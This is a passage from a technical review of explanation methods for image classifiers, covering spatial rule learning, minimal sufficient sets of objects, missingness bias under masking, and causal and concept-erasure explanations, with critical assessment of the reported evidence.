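```

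One rule is that a picture shows a teapot if the spout is to the right of the handle and both have positive relevance. This only covers teapots that face right, so other teapots need further rules. People choose names such as "spout" and "handle" by looking at the images in which a filter was most relevant. Without names, a typical rule is "teapot, if concept 27 is above concept 311", which covered 97 of the 161 images that the network classified as teapots.

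Finzel and colleagues tested CoReX on four pairs of classes, using ResNet50 for the pair of tissue samples and VGG16 for the other three. To check whether the filters in the rules affect the network's classifications, they masked those filters by setting them to zero and measured the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is 1 for a perfect classifier. They had already masked the filters that CoReX drops as irrelevant, so the last two columns show the effect of also masking the filters in the rules.

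| Classes | Filters in rules | Fidelity | F1 before | F1 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and shuffled faces, training images | 44 | 98.6% | 0.99 | 0.30 |
| Same, test images | 31 | 99.8% | 0.99 | 0.67 |
| Women and men, training images | 10 | 100% | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Same, test images | 10 | 99.8% | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| Teapots and vases | 10 | 99.7% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Cancerous and other tissue, training images | 6 | 100% | 0.99 | 0.99 |
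| Same, test images | 7 | 99.8% | 0.94 | 0.94 |

Masking had a large effect only on the shuffled faces. The network classified teapots just as well without any of the filters that the rules mention. Finzel and colleagues still see the results as strong support for the rules, partly because the masked filters are a small share of the total. But the experiment has no control that masks the same number of other relevant filters. It also removes filters without changing how the parts are arranged, so it can't show that the relations matter.

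For some rules, the relations probably don't matter. The most common pattern for "female" in the test photographs was eyes above a smiling mouth. Eyes are above the mouth in any upright face, so the smile must be what distinguishes the classes, and the rule would be clearer without the relation. The smile suggests a bias in the photographs. Learning rules from the same filters without relations would show how much the arrangement adds.

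### Many rules fit the same decisions

For teapots and vases, nearly 500 filters were relevant enough to appear in a rule. With two dozen relations, that allows almost six million statements such as "filter 27 is above filter 311", many of them the same relation stated in reverse. There were only 331 photographs, so some of these statements will separate the classes by chance. Finzel and colleagues learned separate rules from training and test images, and they appear to have measured the fidelity of each set of rules on the images it was learned from. If so, the fidelity figures don't show whether the rules would hold for new images.

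Finzel and colleagues also tried another ILP program, Popper, with two ways of searching for rules. Popper's rules for teapots used 3 filters in one setting and 370 in the other, both with a fidelity of 100%. They note that the explanations from Aleph and Popper contain similar concepts, which they take as a sign of robustness. But rules with 3, 10 and 370 filters give very different accounts of what the network relies on, and fidelity can't be used to choose among them.

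The researcher's choice of relations limits the rules further. CoReX has no relation for "on the opposite side", so it has to describe left-facing and right-facing teapots separately. Rabold and colleagues gave Aleph only "left_of" and "top_of", so any rule for faces had to describe the arrangement of parts with these two relations.

Mistakes in locating the parts also end up in the rules, because Aleph treats every fact as certain. If a detector wrongly labels a shadow on the forehead as a mouth, the facts will place the mouth above the nose. Finzel and colleagues see an advantage in ILP's sensitivity to noise because it makes a classifier's mistakes visible, but this only helps if one can tell them from the explainer's mistakes. In one case, the network correctly recognised a teapot, but the rules did not cover it because the spout filter's relevance in that photograph was below the threshold.

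### Near misses and bird experts

CoReX explains a class by contrasting it with a similar one, much as people often do. For a misclassified image, it can take the rule that covers the most examples and list the conditions the image fails to meet, such as having a spout. Users can also exclude a concept from the rules. One rule for "female" relied on an artefact at the border of a photograph. After the researchers excluded that concept, Aleph found new rules that covered all the previous examples except that photograph. Excluding a concept tidies the explanation but does not change the network, so if the network does respond to the border, the new rules hide the problem.

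To find out whether such explanations are useful, Finzel and colleagues asked four people with experience in ornithology or birding to rank them. A classifier had learned to separate two pairs of similar sparrow species and two pairs of similar blackbird species. In each ranking, the participants ordered four explanations by how useful they were for telling the birds apart: a heatmap, a rule in words, a combination of the two from CoReX, and an official description of the species. The study covered 64 explanations, half of them for sparrows.

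The four participants ranked the combined explanations and the official descriptions above heatmaps alone and words alone. Their agreement, measured with Krippendorff's alpha (where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance), was 0.70 for sparrows but only 0.18 for blackbirds. The preference for the combined explanations isn't surprising, because they contain both the heatmaps and the words, and so few participants provide only weak evidence. The study measured plausibility, so an official description can rank highly without containing any information about the classifier.

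### Moving the parts

The most direct way to test whether a classifier relies on a relation between parts is to change that relation in the image. *Enriching Visual with Verbal Explanations for Relational Concepts* (Rabold, Deininger and colleagues, 2019) does this with LIME-Aleph, which explains one image at a time. The method uses a heatmap to select the most important patches, swaps them in pairs, and runs each altered image through the network. The rule learner Aleph then finds a rule that separates the altered images that the network still assigns to the class from those it does not.

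The test images contained coloured squares on a grid. For a network trained to detect a green square to the left of a blue one, the method recovered exactly that rule from seven versions of one image. It did less well on towers of three squares, which had to have a blue one at the bottom, because it learned rules that were true of towers but too general. One was only that the cyan square couldn't be at the bottom, and another only that it had to be above the blue one. Swapping also requires patches of the same size and shape, and the researchers acknowledge that parts of real photographs are rarely so easy to swap.

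*A Peek Into the Reasoning of Neural Networks* (Ge, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) applies a related idea to networks trained on ImageNet. Its method, VRX, finds the four most important concepts for each of a few classes and connects them in a graph that includes their positions. It then trains a second network to reproduce the classifier's outputs from these graphs. When the researchers moved a fire engine's wheels into the sky, the scores for the wheels' relations to the other parts fell. This shows that the explanation responds to arrangement, but the classifier's own score for "fire engine" would also have to fall to show that the classifier does.

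They also used VRX to correct mistakes. The classifier had got 119 images wrong. After they replaced the parts that VRX had identified as the problem, it got only 5 of them wrong. With random patches instead, it still got 117 wrong. This is better evidence than fidelity, but it mostly supports the choice of parts, since the replacements changed how the parts looked, not how they were arranged. VRX produces a coloured graph instead of a rule, so the reader still has to work out what a "positive" relation between a wheel and a ladder means.

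### Beyond small datasets

Recent research uses relations on a larger scale, but mostly for purposes other than explaining classifiers. *RuleForge* (2026) lists several large collections of visual puzzles, including Bongard-HOI, which has about 53,000 problems based on how people interact with objects in photographs. *Synthesizing Visual Concepts as Vision-Language Programs* (2025) finds a rule from a few labelled images by searching for a short program that separates the positive images from the negative ones. This program describes what the images have in common but does not explain why an existing classifier labels them as it does.

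The same is true of γILP, which Gao, Soldà and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Visual Perceptual to Conceptual First-Order Rule Learning Networks* to learn first-order rules without labelled parts. It groups similar objects, learns rules with unnamed relations between them, and has a language model suggest names for the relations. The tests on data that don't include relations use Kandinsky patterns, artificial pictures of simple shapes.

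Some newer classifiers include locations or relations but do not describe how parts are arranged. The model in *Spatially Grounded Concept-Based Image Classification* (2025) finds concepts in particular regions but scores each region separately. In *Graph Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), a relation is a learned dependence between two concepts, such as one making the other more likely, rather than a spatial relation. *Explainable Scene Understanding with Qualitative Representations and Graph Neural Networks* (2025) comes closer to spatial rules, explaining events in driving scenes through chains of spatial relations between objects over time.

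None of these methods learns spatial rules for an already trained classifier on a large set of ordinary photographs. One obstacle is getting reliable spatial facts. Vision-language models could in principle supply them, but *Concept-RuleNet* (2025) uses such a model only for simple visual attributes, because these models are worse at identifying complex relationships. *RelateAnything* (2026) presents a model that predicts relations between objects in real time and isn't limited to a fixed list. Accuracy scores for predicting relations still need careful interpretation. On one test of spatial relations, a baseline that received only the boxes around the objects, not the image, scored 68.8, so a model with a similar score may not be using the image at all.

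## Finding which objects are enough for a scene to be classified

Rules about which objects matter are easier to obtain than spatial rules because they need only the objects' outlines. One can also test them without looking inside the classifier, by hiding some objects and checking whether the score stays high.

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues did an early version of this in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (2014), using a network that recognises 205 kinds of scene. They removed outlined objects from a photograph one at a time, always choosing the one whose removal least lowered the score for the correct scene, until the network got the scene wrong. The bed remained at the end in 87% of bedrooms, walls in 28% and windows in 21%.

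This procedure finds one set of objects per photograph, but other sets may also be enough. *One Explanation is Not Enough* looked for several by dividing ImageNet photographs into a 7-by-7 grid and searching for small groups of patches that kept 90% of the original probability. For 80% of the photographs, ten patches or fewer were enough, which is at most about a fifth of the area. The paper reports about two non-overlapping groups per photograph on average, although its breakdown lists only one group for 79% of photographs.

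The groups helped people predict the classifier's scores. In one study, 60 students each saw ten pairs of partly covered pictures and guessed which picture in each pair would score higher. Those who saw a graph of the groups, including how the score fell as patches disappeared, got 8.6 right on average, compared with 5.3 and 5.4 for two kinds of heatmap. In a follow-up, students who saw the groups without the graph did significantly worse than those who had it, so a list of sufficient groups gives only part of the benefit.

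Patches have no names, so a group of patches from one photograph can't be compared with a group from another. Vasu and colleagues use outlined objects instead of patches, so each group becomes a list of object names.

### Blurring everything except a few objects

Let x be an image and S some of the objects in it. Vasu and colleagues blur every pixel outside S to produce a new image, x_S. They also soften the edges of the mask, because a sharp edge could give away the shape of a hidden object. S is sufficient for class y if

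f_y(x_S) ≥ 0.95 f_y(x)

where f_y is the classifier's score for y. S is a minimal sufficient set if, in addition, no smaller set within S is sufficient.

The test uses only the score of class y. According to the paper's pseudocode, this score is a logit, the classifier's raw output before it becomes a probability. Another class could score higher than y even when y keeps 95% of its logit, so a sufficient set doesn't guarantee the same label.

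Testing every combination of objects is rarely practical. In *Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers*, Chockler and colleagues (2023) prove an upper limit on the number of minimal sufficient sets, which is 184,756 for an image with 20 objects. Vasu and colleagues therefore use beam search, as Mu and Andreas did for neurons. The search starts with everything blurred and reveals one object at a time. It saves any set that passes the test and extends only the three highest-scoring sets that fail.

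Here is an invented example with three objects, an original score of 10, and therefore a threshold of 9.5:

| Objects left sharp | Score | Sufficient? | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| bed | 9.6 | yes | set aside |
| pillow | 6.1 | no | extend |
| lamp | 4.8 | no | extend |
| pillow, bed | 9.8 | yes | set aside |
| lamp, bed | 9.7 | yes | set aside |
| pillow, lamp | 9.6 | yes | set aside |

No failed sets are left to extend, so the search stops. It then drops "pillow, bed" and "lamp, bed", because the bed is sufficient without the other object. The remaining two sets form the explanation for this image:

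bed ∨ (pillow ∧ lamp)

In a picture with many objects, a beam search of width three can miss some minimal sets. It can also keep an unnecessary object in a set if it never tested the set without that object.

### Assuming that more evidence never hurts

The search doesn't extend a set that has passed, and its formulas contain no negation. Both choices rely on monotonicity, the assumption that revealing more of an image never lowers the score:

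f_y(x_S) ≤ f_y(x_T) whenever T contains all of S

If the classifier is monotonic and the beam is wide enough, the search finds every minimal sufficient set. *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (2025) includes a proof that, for monotonic classifiers, every sufficient explanation overlaps with every necessary one (roughly, a set whose removal changes the prediction).

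Vasu and colleagues say only that scores typically behave this way, and their own results include exceptions. For one of their classifiers, keeping a single minimal set and blurring the rest gave an average of 102.9% of the original score on scenes, so the blurred objects must have been lowering the score in at least some pictures. Vasu and colleagues explain that removing strong evidence for another class can raise the score.

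A monotone formula cannot represent such evidence. If a classifier followed the earlier rule pillow ∧ lamp ∧ ¬sofa and the image showed a bedroom without a sofa, the search would find that the pillow and lamp are sufficient, and the formula would omit the exception for sofas.

### From single images to a whole class

To explain a class, Vasu and colleagues collect the minimal sets of all the images that the classifier assigns to it. They then look for a short list of sets that includes at least one from every image. Finding the shortest list is too hard in general, so they use greedy set cover, which repeatedly picks the set that explains the most images not yet explained. Suppose there are five bedrooms:

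| Image | Minimal sufficient sets |
|---|---|
| 1 | bed; pillow ∧ lamp |
| 2 | bed |
| 3 | wall ∧ bed |
| 4 | wall ∧ bed; pillow ∧ lamp |
| 5 | pillow ∧ lamp |

"Pillow ∧ lamp" explains three images, so it comes first. Images 2 and 3 remain, and each needs its own set. The result is

(pillow ∧ lamp) ∨ bed ∨ (wall ∧ bed)

For n images, the greedy list is at most about ln n times as long as the shortest one, or 4.6 times for 100 images.

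Vasu and colleagues' formula for "bedroom" in ADE20K, limited to sets that explain at least 3% of the images, is:

| Set | Share of bedroom images |
|---|---|
| bed | 26% |
| wall ∧ bed | 25% |
| wall ∧ background | 7% |
| wall ∧ sofa | 5% |
| wall | 4% |
| wall ∧ floor ∧ bed | 3% |

If these six sets are joined with "or" and read as ordinary logic, they reduce to "bed ∨ wall", because any image that satisfies one of the longer sets also contains a wall. That formula is true of almost every indoor photograph. Vasu and colleagues intend the six sets as a tally of cases, so the percentages are an essential part of the explanation. In 26% of the bedrooms the bed was enough by itself, while in another 25% the classifier also needed the wall to reach 95% of its score.

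The reader can't use a tally to predict what the classifier will do with a new image. If a new photograph shows a bed and a wall, the reader has to run the search again to find out whether the bed alone is enough. Each set in a local formula is guaranteed to have passed the test on the image it came from, but the global formula has no such guarantee for other images.

The tally also depends on the 95% threshold. If the bed alone keeps 96% of an image's score, the image counts under "bed", but at 94% it counts under "wall ∧ bed". Walls remained in 28% of the bedrooms in Zhou and colleagues' study, whereas the sets with a wall in this formula add up to 44%. One reason may be that Zhou and colleagues only required the right label. The two studies also used different networks and hid objects in different ways.

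### How a wall can be enough for a bedroom

For 4% of the bedrooms, the wall alone was enough for the classification. Some of these walls may have been distinctive, and an indoor wall rules out classes such as "street". But the classifier may also have recognised the bed through the blur.

In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blurred entire ImageNet photographs and could still roughly tell what many of them showed. Blurring a bed while keeping the wall sharp is therefore not the same as removing the bed. The definition of a sufficient set also excludes the empty set, so the search never tests whether the fully blurred picture passes. If it passes and the score is monotonic, every object in the picture counts as sufficient by itself. Reporting the scores of the fully blurred pictures would show how often this happens.

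Hiding objects can also mislead a classifier by making it respond to the mask, which Jain and colleagues call missingness bias. When they blacked out random patches, the convolutional network ResNet-50 increasingly predicted "crossword puzzle", "maze" and "carton". It often changed its prediction even when they removed the least relevant patches first. Blurring the patches instead reduced the bias but didn't eliminate it. So a set of objects can fail the 95% test because the masked picture looks strange, even if the classifier needed only those objects in the original.

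In *One Explanation is Not Enough*, fewer patches were enough to classify an image when the rest was blurred than when it was black. The paper suggests that black patches create false edges that confuse the network. But information leaking through the blur would also reduce the number of patches needed, so the two effects are hard to separate.

Vision transformers allow a cleaner test, because one can leave out the vectors for the hidden patches without replacing them. Jain and colleagues found that this largely avoided the bias. Vasu and colleagues used blurring for their transformer as well. Transformers can still show the bias if the hidden patches stay in the input. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) shows a brain scan that a transformer correctly classified as "tumor". After irrelevant regions were blacked out, the transformer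 predicted "healthy", although the tumour was still visible.

Sridhar and colleagues correct the bias with a small linear layer that adjusts the classifier's outputs. They train it to give each masked image the label that the classifier gave the original. This takes little computation and needs no access to the network's internals, but it could make an insufficient set of objects look sufficient, because the correction pushes towards the original label even when the mask hides the decisive object.

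### Painting objects out

Vasu and colleagues plan to replace blurring with inpainting, in which a generative model fills the hidden region with plausible content. Lindl, Chaves and Garreau (2026) give an example where this helps in *Inpainting Insights*. To explain how a photograph of a plaster (ImageNet's "band-aid") was classified, they first hid regions by filling them with a plain colour. They tried eight ways of choosing the colour, and none produced an explanation that ranked the plaster as the most important region, but inpainting did.

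The inpainted pictures were also much closer to real photographs by the Fréchet inception distance, which compares a network's activations for two sets of images and is lower when they are more alike. The distance from real photographs was 6.7 with Lindl and colleagues' inpainting model, 30.5 with plain colours and 56.5 with an older inpainting model, so the choice of inpainting model matters a great deal.

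Inpainting can restore the object it was supposed to remove. When Lindl and colleagues masked three rose hips, the inpainting model painted them back in from traces left at the edge of the mask. Widening the mask by a few pixels solved the problem in that picture.

Background is more difficult to remove. In *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description*, Wen, Madinei and Eckstein (2026) used a newer generative model to make 1,306 versions of 307 scenes, each without one object or group of objects, and had people check the results. They did not remove anything that covered more than 30% of the picture, nor did they remove walls, ground or sky, because this would distort the whole scene. Five of the six sets in the bedroom formula contain a wall, which they would have left in place.

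Testing sufficiency is also harder than removing one object, because it requires replacing everything except one or two objects. A generative model given only a bed will probably paint a bedroom around it, and the classifier would then recognise the bedroom from what the model added.

### Explaining several classes at once

A formula for one class may also fit another. "Wall ∧ sofa" explains 5% of the bedrooms but would suit a living room better. Vasu and colleagues therefore also build an explanation list, an ordered series of rules in which the first match determines the class.

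To choose the next rule, the algorithm counts the unexplained images that have a given minimal set, and groups them by the class that the classifier predicted. The most common class becomes the rule's conclusion, and images from other classes count as errors. The algorithm picks the set with the fewest errors and, if there is a tie, the one that explains the most images. In this invented example, no image belongs to more than one row:

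| Set | Bedrooms | Living rooms | Kitchens | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bed | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| stove | 0 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| wall ∧ sofa | 3 | 25 | 0 | 3 |
| wall | 4 | 6 | 5 | 9 |

The list is:

1. If bed, then bedroom.
2. If stove, then kitchen.
3. If wall ∧ sofa, then living room.
4. If wall, then living room.
5. Otherwise, bedroom.

The last rule uses the most common prediction overall.

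If a list exists that makes no errors on the images used to build it, the algorithm will find one. But a set of objects that occurs in only one image also has no errors, so the algorithm ranks it above a set that explains 100 images with one mistake. This could fill the top of the list with rules that each fit a single image and do badly on new ones.

### How well the lists match the classifier

Vasu and colleagues tested the method on the ten ADE20K scene classes with the most images, and on Pascal-Parts, which outlines the parts of objects. They trained a convolutional network (VGG-19) and a vision transformer (ViT-B) on each dataset. The table shows how often the explanation list matched the classifier on validation images. It also gives the average score, as a share of the original, when only one minimal set is left sharp and when the objects from all the minimal sets are hidden.

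| Dataset | Classifier | List matches classifier | One set kept | All sets hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADE20K | VGG-19 | 73.5% | 0.992 | 0.113 |
| ADE20K | ViT-B | 75.7% | 1.029 | 0.314 |
| Pascal-Parts | VGG-19 | 50.3% | 0.961 | 0.219 |
| Pascal-Parts | ViT-B | 53.5% | 0.955 | 0.339 |

The high scores with one set kept are expected, because the search only accepts sets that keep at least 95% of the score. The low scores with all sets hidden are more informative, but a set typically contains about three objects, so hiding every object from every set may blur most of the picture. There is no control that hides an equally large area of other objects, which would show how much of the drop is due to the blur.

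For scenes, the lists match the classifier on about three in four images. NeSyFOLD's rules matched their own classifier on only 46% of images of ten kinds of room, but rooms are harder to tell apart than scenes that include streets. The comparison may also favour the lists because of how images are matched to rules. Vasu and colleagues describe each image as matching a rule through one of its own minimal sets. If they did this for validation images too, they had to run the classifier on each image to find those sets, whereas NeSyFOLD's rules use only the filter outputs.

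Vasu and colleagues go further and claim that the lists explain about 85% of the classifier's behaviour. They get this figure by dividing the best result, 75.7%, by the classifier's own accuracy of roughly 90%. But they define a list's accuracy as how often it matches the classifier's decision, including when the classifier is wrong. A perfect list would score 100% on this measure whatever the classifier's accuracy, so the right figure is the undivided 75.7%.

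Comparing the list with the true labels would not have made the division correct, because a list's accuracy doesn't determine its fidelity. Even the generous calculation gives less than 60% for Pascal-Parts.

In a separate result, the formulas for "street" and "bedroom", with 20 sets per class, also covered about 85% of the validation images. Coverage measures whether the formula includes a reason that applies to an image, not whether it separates one class from another. Vasu and colleagues show coverage curves for only these two classes, and earlier results suggest that coverage may be lower for other scenes.

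### Fewer outlines to draw

The earlier results come from *Beyond Local Explanations* (Vasu, Rathore and Tadepalli, 2025), which uses nearly the same method. The researchers also tried to reduce the work of outlining objects. For datasets of birds and cars, they outlined parts such as "beak" and "headlight" in only 15% of the images. For each remaining image, a program finds a similar labelled image and cuts the unlabelled one into 60 segments. It then matches each segment to a point in the labelled image by comparing activations from several layers of a network, and copies the label at that point.

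*Generating Part-Based Global Explanations Via Correspondence* (Rathore and Tadepalli, 2025) tested this kind of transfer on 158 classes that already had part labels. On average, 84% of the segments got the right label. If the errors were independent, a set of three segments would be labeled entirely correctly only about 60% of the time.

*Beyond Local Explanations* measured coverage strictly: a test image counts only if one of its own minimal sets is in the formula. Average coverage per class was:

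| Dataset | Labels available | VGG19 | ResNet101 | DenseNet121 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADE20K scenes | 150 | 48.5% | 53.5% | 52.1% |
| Birds | 9 | 56.7% | 59.2% | 58.3% |
| Cars | 9 | 98.5% | 99.3% | 97.2% |

For scenes, the standard deviation of coverage between classes was about 25 percentage points, so 85% coverage for two classes is weak evidence about the rest. Some sets also didn't generalize to new images. "Background, cabinet and wall" explained 15% of the training images for "kitchen" but only 3% of the test images.

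The excellent figures for cars may partly reflect the small number of possible sets. Nine labels allow only 511, so a test image is much more likely to share a set with the training images. A set such as "headlight ∧ hood" would also fit most of the 196 car models in the dataset. Rathore and Tadepalli acknowledge that one explanation may hold for several classes, and that their formulas therefore can't replace the classifier.

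They also add spatial relations to the formulas. In one example, "head and body" covers 19% of the images of a bird class, while "head above body" covers 54%, because the second formula also counts larger sets of parts that include a head and a body. They compute the relations from the parts' positions after the search has finished. They don't move any parts, so the coverage doesn't show that the classifier depends on how the parts are arranged.

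### Asking questions about the formulas

A global explanation can contain too many sets to read through comfortably. *GLARE* (Vasu and Mangannavar, 2026) stores the minimal sets for each image in a database and lets users ask about them in ordinary language. A language model, Gemma 2 9B, translates the question into a database query, and a second model turns the result into a sentence. The system also shows pictures with the relevant objects highlighted.

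The researchers defined 24 types of query, such as how often two objects occur together or which objects distinguish two classes. They generated 50,000 practice questions from these and fine-tuned the model on them. The test was whether the model's query returned the same result as the correct one:

| Questions | Correct results |
|---|---|
| Same types as in training | 95.2% |
| Same types, with spelling errors | 79.6% |
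| Same types, with words missing | 42.6% |
| Same types, in unfamiliar wording | 45.1% |
| New types of query | 19.5% |
| Different dataset (Pascal) | 89.6% |

A simple program that matches fixed word patterns got 74.4% on the first kind of question and 48.7% on those with spelling errors. The language model clearly helps, and what it learned carries over to a new vocabulary of objects. But the model got only 12% of informally worded questions right and none of those with double negation, which matters because real users won't keep to the templates.

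Failures are also hard to notice. Over 99% of the queries for unfamiliar questions ran without an error, because the model tends to fall back on the closest query it has learned. This may be worse for a user than an error message, since the system answers a different question without warning, though Vasu and Mangannavar regard it as a graceful way to fail.

GLARE can give a misleading answer even when its query is correct. When asked which objects appear with sculptures in living rooms, it answered that sculptures most often appear with walls (80% of the time) and sofas (60%). These percentages are based on 15 images and seem to count only objects that the explanations marked as important, since nearly all living rooms have walls. A reader would take the answer as a fact about living rooms, but it describes which objects kept the classifier's score high in blurred photographs.

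The evaluation compares GLARE's answers with the database, so it can't reveal errors in the explanations themselves. It also didn't involve human users. Vasu and Mangannavar conclude that the interface makes global explanations substantially more usable, but their experiments only measure how accurately it translates questions.

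## Erasing concepts to find which are sufficient and which are necessary

Vasu and colleagues' sufficient sets don't directly show which concepts are necessary. If a bed is enough for the classifier to answer "bedroom", but a pillow and a lamp together are also enough, removing the bed alone doesn't change the answer. Research on logic has precise definitions of sufficient and necessary sets. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) applies these definitions to concepts. Its method erases concepts from the network's activations, so it doesn't require outlined objects or masked pictures.

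### Abductive and contrastive explanations

Suppose a classifier M gives an input v the class k, and the input consists of features v₁ to vₙ, such as pixels. An abductive explanation is a minimal set X of features that fixes the prediction whatever values the other features take:

for every input x: if xᵢ = vᵢ for all i in X, then M(x) = k

A contrastive explanation is a minimal set Y of features whose change can alter the prediction:

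for some input x: xᵢ = vᵢ for all i outside Y, and M(x) ≠ k

One image can have many explanations of each kind, and they can differ in size.

Suppose the features of a ship photograph are three concepts, harbour, mast and water, each of which can be kept or erased. The classifier labels the photograph "ship" as long as the harbour is kept, or the mast and water are both kept. The minimal sufficient sets are therefore {harbour} and {mast, water}. Changing the label requires erasing at least one member of each set, so the contrastive sets are {harbour, mast} and {harbour, water}.

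A hitting set contains at least one member of every set in a collection. The contrastive sets are the minimal hitting sets of the sufficient sets, and vice versa. For example, the minimal hitting sets of {harbour, mast} and {harbour, water} are {harbour} and {mast, water}. Anyone who has all the sets of one kind can therefore work out the other kind without running the classifier again.

Finding the sets is hard when the features are pixels. To prove that a set is abductive, a program has to show that no picture containing those pixels gets a different label. Even if each of the other pixels could only be visible or hidden, 1,000 of them would allow 2¹⁰⁰⁰ pictures. SAT and SMT solvers, which search for values that satisfy a list of constraints, can rule out many pictures at once, but Canizales and colleagues note that they require too much computation for modern networks.

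*Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* proves that deciding whether a set is an explanation of either kind is co-NP-complete. Roughly, a counterexample is quick to check once found, but there is no known efficient way to show that none exists. Logic-based methods often avoid this problem by requiring a linear or monotonic model, but image classifiers are neither.

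### Causes and absences

The theory of actual causality leads to similar definitions. *Explaining Image Classifiers* (Chockler and Halpern, 2024) uses a version in which an event is a cause of an outcome if three conditions hold. First, the event and the outcome both happened. Second, changing the event would prevent the outcome, possibly with some other facts held at their actual values. Third, no smaller part of the event meets the second condition.

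Holding facts fixed matters when one cause pre-empts another. Suppose Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock gets there first. Without Suzy's throw, Billy's rock would have broken the bottle, so her throw fails a simple "but for" test of causation. It passes if we hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock didn't hit the bottle.

An explanation has to do more than a cause. It must guarantee the outcome across a chosen set of situations. It must also include part of a cause in each situation where the explanation and the outcome both occur, and contain nothing superfluous. For a picture of a cat, the situations might be the original photograph and every partly covered version. The ears and nose could then be one explanation, and the tail and hind paws another.

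Chockler and Halpern also consider how to explain why a classifier found nothing, such as when it labels a brain scan "no tumor". Tumours are so rare that the answer is nearly always "no tumor" whatever most of the pixels are, so a single pixel can come close to meeting the definition of an explanation. They suggest calculating the probabilities from patients whom doctors suspect of having a tumour, and requiring near certainty. The explanation then has to include pixels from all the likely sites. If doctors know the minimum size of a tumour, a net of healthy pixels with gaps smaller than that would also be enough.

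This is a proposal without an experiment. The tools that Chockler and Halpern discuss build explanations from a ranking of pixels, but a tumour could be anywhere in the brain, so there is no obvious ranking to start from.

### ReX: a search for sufficient pixels

*Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) turns the causal definitions into a tool called ReX. ReX treats each pixel as either visible or masked, and records whether the classifier still gives the original label. Masking one pixel doesn't change another, so a case like Suzy and Billy's can't arise. An explanation is then a minimal set of pixels sufficient for the original label.

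ReX only approximates such a set:

1. It divides the image into four random rectangles and tests every combination of them. A rectangle gets more "responsibility" the fewer other rectangles it needs to keep the label.
2. It divides the promising rectangles again, typically until they contain fewer than ten pixels.
3. It repeats this from 20 random starting divisions and averages the results into a ranking of pixels.
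4. It reveals pixels in order of rank until the original label returns.

The set of pixels ReX finds is always sufficient but may include some that aren't needed. On ImageNet photographs, it covered an average of 3.3% of the image for ResNet50 and 16.9% for a vision transformer. For the best of the other tools, the figures were 4.9% and 22.5%, even though Chockler and colleagues applied the same final step to those tools' rankings. ReX took about six seconds per image.

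So a small set of pixels may keep the label but lose most of the classifier's confidence. In an example from *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations*, a classifier recognised a washbasin with a confidence of 0.6, but the sufficient pixels alone kept the label with a confidence of only 0.04. Across three classifiers, about 4% of the pixels were enough on average to keep the label. Sets that also changed the label when removed and reproduced the original confidence took up about 53% of the image.

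ReX can also find several separate explanations in one image, such as four in a photograph of a starfish. This complicates deletion tests, which usually treat a fast drop in the classifier's score as a sign of a good explanation. Chockler and colleagues argue that the score should fall slowly if the image contains several sufficient sets, because the classifier can still use another set after one is deleted. A method that finds only one set may do better on this test than a method that finds them all.

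### Where the causal and logical definitions meet

*Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations* proves that the causal and logical definitions coincide in certain cases. A set of pixels that guarantees the label in every possible situation is an abductive explanation. A set that keeps the label when everything else is masked, which is what ReX looks for, matches a contrastive explanation if the starting point is the fully masked picture. The set is then a minimal change that gives this masked picture the original label.

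The proofs apply to the definitions, not to ReX's output, and assume a causal model with only two layers (inputs and output), independent inputs, and a classifier that doesn't give every input the same class. In one photograph of a ladybird, a few pixels were sufficient for "ladybug", but revealing at most 20 more changed the classification to "eft", a young newt. An abductive explanation would have ruled this out. The paper's algorithms approximate the stronger definitions by testing a small selection of masked images. This took about 6 seconds per image for two convolutional networks and 16 for a transformer.

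The independence assumption is reasonable for pixels but less so for concepts. Chockler and colleagues warn that it may fail for concept bottleneck models. The concepts "harbour" and "water" are also hard to separate in a network's activations.

### Concept vectors from text

Canizales and colleagues split a classifier into an encoder, which turns the image into a vector z, and a head, which turns z into a class. They erase concepts from z and run the head on what is left.

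The researchers take their concept vectors from CLIP's text network, so they don't need the example pictures that TCAV uses. For "harbour", they insert the word into dozens of captions, such as "a photo of a harbour" and "a sketch of a harbour", and average the captions' vectors. CLIP puts texts and images in separate regions of a shared space. To make them comparable, the researchers subtract the average text vector from each concept vector and the average image vector from each image vector.

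A concept's strength in an image is the cosine similarity between the concept's vector and the image's vector, and it can be negative. "Flight (−)" means the image's vector points away from "flight" compared with the average image. A sufficient set can therefore include evidence that something is missing, which Vasu and colleagues' formulas cannot express.

The classifier's own vectors belong to a different space, so the researchers train a linear map from one to the other. They choose W and d to minimise the average of

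‖W z + d − z_CLIP‖²

over the training images, where z_CLIP is CLIP's vector for the same image. A second linear map, trained in the opposite direction, brings the edited vector back.

To check the maps, the researchers trained linear detectors in the classifiers' own spaces to output 1 for images with a concept and 0 for images without it. These are the outputs for "horns" in one set of images:

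| Classifier | Original | To CLIP and back | "Wings" erased on the way | "Horns" erased on the way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.42 |
| VGG19 | 0.99 | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.28 |

For ResNet18, erasing "horns" has a clear effect and erasing "wings" has little, but much of the horn signal remains. For VGG19, mapping to CLIP and back removes more of that signal than the erasure does. One likely reason is that 4,096 numbers are compressed into 512. Explanations for VGG19 may therefore describe these mappings as much as the classifier.

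The vocabulary starts with about 13,000 words common in image captions. The researchers remove function words, near-synonyms and words too close to the class names, which leaves 1,500. For each classifier, they keep the 150 to 300 words with the highest average strength, positive or negative.

### Three ways to erase a concept

Canizales and colleagues' own method, orthogonal erasure, makes the smallest change to z that sets the scores of the erased concepts to zero and leaves the other scores as they were. A concept's score here is the dot product of its vector with z. The edited vector is

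r = z − C G⁺ (Cᵀz − t),  with G = CᵀC

The columns of C are the concept vectors. G⁺ is the pseudoinverse of G, which also works when some concept vectors are combinations of others. The list t contains the target scores, which are zero for erased concepts and the old scores for the rest.

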